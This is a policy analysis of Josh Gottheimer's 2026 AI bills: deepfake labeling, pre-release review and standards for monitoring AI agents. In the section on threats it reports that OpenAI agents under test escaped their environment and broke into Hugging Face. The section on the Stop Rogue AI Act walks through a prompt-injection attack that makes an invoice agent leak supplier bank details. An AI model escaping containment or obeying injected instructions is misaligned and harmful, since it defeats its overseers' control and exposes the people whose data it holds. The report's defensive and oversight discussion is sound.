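Gottheimer announced the Spot the Fakes Act on July 1, 2026, with Kean and Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. He introduced it the next day as H.R. 9578 (*Spot the Fakes Act*, 2026). It would require AI-made content to carry a metadata label, which is information stored inside a file that software can read to tell how the file was made.

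The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, would write rules on how the label must appear, after consulting the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards. The FTC would then enforce the rules "as it does any other consumer protection violation", according to his office's *Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Legislation to Require Labels on AI-Generated Content* (2026). That means investigating offenders, taking them to court and settling cases.

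The bill is broad. Gottheimer's announcement refers to "all AI-generated content", and he spoke of what Americans are "seeing, reading, or hearing". Plain text is hard to label because it has no metadata once someone copies it into an email. Edited photographs are also hard to label. In 2024 Meta reworded its AI label after photographers complained that it appeared on real pictures they had only touched up. The FTC would have to decide how much editing makes a picture "AI-generated".

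The weakest part of the bill is who it requires to add the label. Steptoe reports that this is a person who "owns or controls" the AI-made content. With most AI tools, that person is probably the user. OpenAI's terms, for example, assign the output to whoever requested it, and Arkansas gives ownership to the person who supplied the prompt, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*. A lawyer could argue that the AI company controls the file while it is on the company's servers, but the bill would be much clearer if it named the company.

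This also affects enforcement, because the FTC could check whether each of the few dozen companies that make most of the popular video generators adds a label, but it could not check millions of users. Many of those users are private individuals doing nothing commercial, and the agency doesn't normally police them.

Two competing bills handle this better. The *AI Labeling Act 2026*, from Senators Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Mark Warner, would make AI companies add a visible label and a machine-readable one. Large platforms would have to flag labeled content and could not remove the labels, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images*. In the House, Gottheimer's fellow commission co-chair Valerie Foushee reintroduced Eshoo's bill in April 2026. According to S&P Global (2026), it would have NIST set up task forces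 within 90 days to develop standards for metadata, watermarks and digital fingerprints.

Gottheimer had already supported a bill that put the duty on AI companies and platforms, but two years later he led one that seems to put it mainly on users. He doesn't explain the change in his announcement. The later bill is simpler and lets the FTC and NIST change the technical rules as the technology develops, but neither advantage requires putting the duty on users.

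### How a label works, and how it gets lost

Gottheimer's office says the bill builds on a voluntary standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose backers include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and the BBC.

Suppose someone uses a commercial AI tool to make a video in which a famous investor recommends a fund that doesn't exist. If the tool follows the C2PA standard, it adds a record to the video file that identifies the video as AI-made and includes the tool's name. The record also contains a hash, a short code that the tool calculates from the file's contents. Recalculating the hash would give a different result if anyone had changed the video. The tool then adds a digital signature, which shows who issued the record and that nobody has altered it.

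When the user uploads the video, the social network's software can read the record, check the signature and recalculate the hash. If everything matches, the network can show viewers an "AI-generated" notice. The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't rely on judging whether the video looks fake, which detection software does and sometimes gets wrong.

But the label is easy to lose:

- **Re-encoding.** Social networks compress uploaded videos into new files that suit different phones and connections. Unless the network deliberately carries the record over and signs it again, the new file has no label.
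- **Screenshots and screen recordings.** These create a new file from what is on the screen. The invisible record was never on the screen, so it isn't in the new file.
- **Tools that add no label.** A scammer can run an open-weights video model on their own computer and turn off any labeling code, or use a foreign service that ignores American rules.

A user can also delete the label with free software. The signature reveals changes to the label but cannot prevent someone from removing it. A video without a label could therefore be genuine footage or a fake that has lost its label.

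According to Steptoe's summary, the bill leaves room for a partial solution by allowing "other technological means" that NIST's director considers suitable for "indelible verification of provenance". Ordinary metadata is easy to remove, but an invisible watermark hidden in the picture itself can often survive compression and sometimes a screen recording. If the metadata is lost, the C2PA standard allows a watermark to point to a stored copy of the provenance record. However, a determined person can damage many watermarks, and a scammer's own tool need not add one.

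### How often viewers see the labels

Platforms often fail to label AI-made content even when nobody tries to hide its origin. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where many people would miss it. The same month Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that several major platforms had labeled about 30 percent of the 516 AI-made posts in its test.

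Both tests measured what viewers saw, not how often the data stayed in the file, so some of the failures may have come from platforms that received the label and didn't display it. This matters for the Spot the Fakes Act because Steptoe lists no duty for platforms to preserve or show the label. Gottheimer's office says only that the bill would "help" platforms identify AI-made content. If platforms kept labeling 30 percent of it, people might trust the other 70 percent more, because they would expect fakes to have a label.

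The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, rejects compulsory labels. Its *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024) calls them neither reasonable nor effective, and argues that policymakers should build trust in online content generally instead of singling out AI. It has a point, since a real video with a false caption can mislead people as badly as a deepfake. But that is a better reason to label genuine footage too, which the C2PA standard already allows, than to give up on labels.

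Liccardo replies to such criticism that the bill is one "tool in a much larger toolbox". The Mozilla Foundation took a similar view in a 2024 report, rating machine-readable labels only "fair" as a remedy and recommending that they be combined with detection tools and public education. Labels can expose AI-made video when its maker is careless, and a lot of it comes from people who want clicks and wouldn't bother to remove a label. They would also help a journalist who obtains the original file. These are real benefits for little effort, provided that the AI tool adds the label automatically.

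Labels help much less with the harms that Gottheimer and his co-sponsors have talked about most. A retiree who answers a call from a cloned voice never receives a file, so there is no metadata to check. A bill by Eric Sorensen, an Illinois Democrat, would require disclosures in AI robocalls and fits that case better, although criminals would ignore that rule too. A student in a fake nude image suffers even if everyone knows it is fake, which is why Morelle's bill says that a disclaimer is no defense. *Federations support Spot the Fakes Act in fight against online antisemitism*, from Jewish Federations of North America, argues that the act would protect people from hate and harassment. Labels could expose an impersonation, but they would not make a hateful cartoon less hateful.

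### Its chances

PolicySoup's *H.R. 9578 (119th)* shows that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. On August 3, 2026, Steptoe still listed it as only introduced. In *Congress's AI bill pile-up*, Constantin (2026) judged that almost none of the AI bills introduced around that time were likely to pass. Like Gottheimer's other pending bills, it will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends.

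If Gottheimer reintroduces his bill, he should have a fair chance of getting some kind of label law from the new Democratic House. Bloomberg Law notes that there is no federal standard for tracing AI-made media, and Gottheimer has also called for deepfake protections in a broader federal AI law. But Foushee's bill would compete with his for the same committee's time. He could sensibly combine the two by keeping his provision for durable labels and adding her bill's duty on AI companies. He should also add the Senate bill's ban on stripping labels, since labels are of little use if they disappear on upload.

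## Dangerous models and AI agents: calls for mandatory review and the Stop Rogue AI Act

In 2026, Gottheimer also addressed dangerous AI models, such as those that can break into a water utility's network. He questioned Anthropic about its security and called for developers to share dangerous models with the government before release. In September, he and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill on self-directed AI systems, or AI agents. The bill would not require the review he had called for, and most companies would not have to follow the standards it would create.

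### The threat he describes

Gottheimer warned on July 21, 2026, that AI lets "a small cell or a hostile government move at machine speed", whereas the September 11 attacks took years of planning, training camps and dozens of people. He was speaking at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on how well the government has carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, and he co-chairs the committee's review of them. In his office's *At Intelligence Committee Hearing to Review 9/11 Commission Findings* (2026), he named the power grid, water systems and ports as targets the country must defend from cyberattack.

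The comparison works better for hacking than for an attack like September 11. A model can look for software flaws, write code to exploit them and try it on thousands of systems at once, which used to take a team of specialists. It cannot recruit hijackers or get them onto a plane. Even with hacking, someone who used a model to get into a water company's network would usually need to know how that plant's pumps and controls work before doing lasting damage.

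According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported on the day Gottheimer spoke that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident supports his point about speed, but an American company had lost control of its own agents, and no terrorist cell or hostile government was involved. A law aimed only at terrorists and foreign spies would miss incidents like this one.

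### Two letters to Anthropic

In April 2026 Gottheimer wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, after internal source code for the company's programming tool, Claude Code, leaked for the second time. He warned that the United States would lose its competitive edge in national security if a rival replicated Claude, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks*. He also wanted Anthropic to do more to stop Chinese companies from distilling its models. A hacking group backed by the Chinese Communist Party had misused Claude the year before, and he feared more such attacks with Mythos, a stronger model Anthropic was about to announce.

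Gottheimer also asked why Anthropic had rolled back some of its safety protocols. He was probably referring to a change in February 2026, when the company dropped a pledge not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance.

Anthropic told Axios that the leak came from human error in packaging a software release, was not a security breach and exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. The code belonged to the programming tool, so a competitor could learn how Anthropic builds its product but could not run Claude from it. Still, leaking its code twice raises doubts about how well the company guards the model itself. Anthropic's statement also left out the safety protocols, which were the more important question.

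Gottheimer began the letter by supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and he criticized the Trump administration for barring Claude from government contracts. He wanted the government to keep using Claude, so he had reason to care whether Anthropic could protect it.

His second letter concerned Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave about forty companies access to Mythos so they could find weaknesses in important systems before attackers did. Gottheimer had learned that participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from telling other organizations about the flaws they found. He asked Anthropic to cancel that part of the agreement. He argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller hospitals that rely on similar software. He asked OpenAI to allow the same kind of sharing in its own program, Trusted Access for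 Cyber.

Anthropic then announced exceptions that let participants share urgent threats with trusted partners. Gottheimer welcomed the change in a May 18 release from his office, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), which presents it as a response to his letter. The timing fits, though Anthropic may have heard the same complaint from participants.

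Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, because anyone who knows about it could leak it. Gottheimer allowed for this by asking only for sharing with vetted, trusted organizations. He did not address what those organizations should do when no fix exists yet, which is when a warning is most useful and most dangerous.

### Review before release

Anthropic changed its terms in the Glasswing episode without any law forcing it to, which is slightly awkward for the argument Gottheimer made two weeks later. On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth". In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026),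 he said that before releasing models with dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or creating new biological weapons, developers must share them with the government and with "relevant critical infrastructure entities", which presumably include power and water companies. He added that the process "can't be bureaucratic", but "it shouldn't be optional".

He did not specify most of what a law would have to settle, including who would decide that a model is dangerous, how long the review could take, and whether the government could block a release. Giving a power company a model 30 days early, for example, so it could find and patch its own weak points would make the review an early warning, much like a compulsory version of Glasswing. Developers would fight the review much harder if officials could refuse permission for a release, which would make it a licensing system. Gottheimer spoke only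 of sharing, which suggests he meant early access without the power to block a release.

Supporters of voluntary review have a good argument, which Gottheimer partly supported when he acknowledged that "good actors" had worked quickly with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos. If the few companies that can build such models already cooperate, a mandate may mainly add paperwork and delay. The Trump administration also worries about the cost of regulation. Around the start of September, American officials pressed other G20 governments to avoid security rules that could hinder profits or change how AI products work, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

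Lawler argues from competition, although he is opposing a pause on AI rather than a review. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported him saying that if the United States "taps the brakes while others floor it", the result will be "someone else's AI". Flexibility also has a practical advantage, because researchers are still working out how to test whether a model is dangerous, and officials can revise a voluntary test much faster than Congress can amend a law.

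Gottheimer answers that the country cannot count on companies always cooperating, and he is right. A leading company loses little by waiting a few weeks, but one that is behind and short of money has a strong reason to skip the review, and its safety work may well need the most checking. His warning about "bad actors" is a less convincing case for a mandate, because a Chinese laboratory could still publish a model's weights without US review. Mandatory review makes most sense as a check on careless American companies.

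It would not catch all of their mistakes either. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a review just before public release would have come too late. To prevent such cases, a law would have to cover models that developers are still testing or using only internally.

The government can restrict AI models even without mandatory review. In the same month as the order, the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to Mythos, according to Lau and colleagues. That was much harsher than a review and came after the model was available. Companies might reasonably prefer a short, predictable review before release.

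In his June statement Gottheimer said he was working with colleagues on legislation to address national security risks from AI. He does not appear to have introduced a bill that would make the review mandatory. In July his fellow commission co-chair Ted Lieu went further, introducing a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office. Lieu's bill has the enforcement powers that Gottheimer found missing from the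 White House order, but a shutdown order would come after someone had noticed the danger.

### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

Gottheimer had also objected to voluntary standards in March 2026, when the White House published a framework for AI legislation that would broadly preempt, or override, state AI laws. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026), he said that "voluntary standards won't do the trick" and accepted preemption only if Congress replaces the state laws with a standard that is "truly comprehensive and protects Americans". He wanted strong accountability for AI companies, better protection against deepfakes, and safe models and agents.

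His condition is sensible. If a state required developers to report serious safety incidents, and Congress cancelled that rule with a law that covered only child safety, residents would lose the incident reports and get nothing in their place. But "truly comprehensive" is vague enough to let Gottheimer reject almost any compromise, since no single bill is likely to cover everything he listed.

The FRONTIER Act is a practical test of his position. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23 as a narrower version of their earlier draft, which the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy turned down in June. The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

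The FRONTIER Act would require developers of frontier models to publish model cards, which describe a model and its limits, and to adopt plans for managing risk. It also provides for independent audits and safety incident reports, with requirements that vary by developer size. In return, it would set a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risks, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

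The sponsors argue that the bill's focus on a handful of companies would spare startups unnecessary red tape and avoid a patchwork of fifty state laws. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who backs the bill, concedes that it is "not perfect" but wants a bill that can pass.

By Gottheimer's own standards, the FRONTIER Act is better than the White House framework because its requirements are mandatory and it would override state rules mainly on subjects it regulates itself. However, it relies on independent auditors and does not clearly give the government the early access to models that he demanded in June. It also does not cover deepfakes or jobs.

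Gottheimer was not among the six sponsors of H.R. 9925 in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and he does not seem to have taken a public position on it. He may still support the bill, but his commission's verdict on the earlier draft makes that less likely. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce and the Science committees. The Center Square reported in August that no federal AI framework had left committee in either chamber.

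### How the Stop Rogue AI Act would work

A month before their agents bill, Gottheimer and Lawler jointly asked the Federal Trade Commission to declare that good-faith efforts to stop AI models from discriminating are never deceptive, according to *Gottheimer, Lawler Urge FTC to Protect Anti-Discrimination Safeguards in AI* (2026), from Gottheimer's office.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST one year after enactment to write standards, guidelines and best practices for organizations that use AI agents. This guidance would cover finding agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them and cutting off their access, according to his office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

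Suppose a clerk at a manufacturing company installs an AI agent, without telling the IT department, to process invoices. She gives it her password so that it can read her email and use the accounting system, and the company can't tell from its records that she isn't doing all the work herself. Then a fraudster uses a trick called prompt injection, emailing an invoice with hidden text that instructs the agent to send back every supplier's bank details, and the agent does it.

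If the company followed the standards, it would first look for agents on its network, for example by checking which computers regularly contact an AI provider. It would list each agent in a machine-readable inventory that stays up to date. It would then ask for proof of who built and operates the clerk's agent, rather than take the vendor's word. If the agent had no such proof, the company could block it.

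If the company kept the agent, it could give it a separate account with permission to read invoices but not to email files to strangers. The monitoring software would flag the attempt to send out bank details, and the company could shut off the agent's account while the clerk carried on working. A log that nobody could secretly alter would show what the agent had done.

Finding the agent is the difficult part. If it runs on an employee's laptop under her name, its activity can look a lot like hers, and a criminal who builds an agent to break in will not register it. The standards would therefore help most with agents that employees install carelessly or that come hidden inside a vendor's software. These are real problems, and Gottheimer's office says most organizations have no reliable way to know how many unauthorized agents they have.

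The Hugging Face incident, which his office cites in support of the bill, is a different kind of problem because the agents belonged to another company, OpenAI. Hugging Face could not have listed them in an inventory before they broke in, although good monitoring might have caught them sooner. OpenAI was better placed to stop them, by monitoring its own agents and cutting them off when they left the test environment. The standards could help with that too, but only if OpenAI followed them.

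### Who would have to comply

Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. Axios describes the contractor requirement as applying to companies that bid for new federal contracts. For most other organizations, the standards would be voluntary. NIST would work with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks, to add the standards to existing federal guidance.

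Gottheimer said the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", after pointing out that drivers also need license plates and insurance, IANS reported. But driving without a license is illegal, while the bill would still allow a private company to let an unidentified agent run on its network. His office's account of the bill includes no insurance requirement and no rule for who pays when an agent causes damage.

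This is also hard to reconcile with his statement in March that voluntary standards would not work. He could fairly reply that NIST has to write a standard before Congress can make anyone follow it, and that a binding bill might have lost him the support of Lawler, who says America must not "regulate ourselves into second place". Yet the two were evidently willing to write a binding rule for groceries, since they were also promoting a bill that would ban grocery stores and delivery platforms from using AI and personal data to charge customers different prices for the same product.

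The contractor requirement could still affect AI agents sold outside government. Nair (2026), in *Congress Is Building the Scaffolding*, notes that the bill creates no private-sector mandate or new enforcement agency, but argues that federal buying rules often become industry standards. A company that adds identity checks and secure logs to its agents for the Pentagon would probably sell the same version to hospitals and banks, since maintaining two versions costs more. The strength of this effect depends on whether the rule covers all of a contractor's agents or only those it uses on government work.

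A Senate bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would put more pressure on the companies that sell agents by having the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet them and assess their security. That would help the manufacturer, which would struggle to investigate every vendor itself.

### Supporters and critics

The bill's supporters include three companies that could profit from it. Palo Alto Networks sells security software, GoDaddy sells domain names, and Infoblox sells tools for managing the domain name system, which connects internet names to addresses. In its statement of support, Infoblox praised the bill for promoting the use of the domain name system to find AI agents. A federal standard based on that system would help Infoblox's business.

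This doesn't make the bill bad. Companies that protect networks know a lot about what can go wrong, and Infoblox and GoDaddy called for open standards that would work with different companies' products. Two advocacy groups, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, also support the bill. But NIST should consult hospitals, small manufacturers and others who would have to pay for the tools, rather than relying mainly on the companies selling them.

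A critic quoted by PYMNTS in March 2026, before Gottheimer announced the bill, complained that NIST was already too slow. The agency was consulting on standards for AI agents and planned listening sessions in April. The critic said it was responding to a fast-moving technology with "more listening sessions, more convening". The bill's one-year deadline partly addresses that complaint. But if Congress passed it in mid-2027, the standards might not be ready until mid-2028, and agencies would then need time to put them into contracts. By then many companies will have chosen their agent software and given it access to their systems.

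The bill has made little visible progress. Axios reported that Gottheimer and Lawler were introducing it on September 3, but Gottheimer's office dates the introduction to September 9 and gives no bill number. Palo Alto Networks, in its statement of support, calls it by a different title, the AI Agent Standardization and Security Act. Gottheimer was still urging Congress to "get this done" on September 21, and there is no sign that a committee has voted on the bill since.
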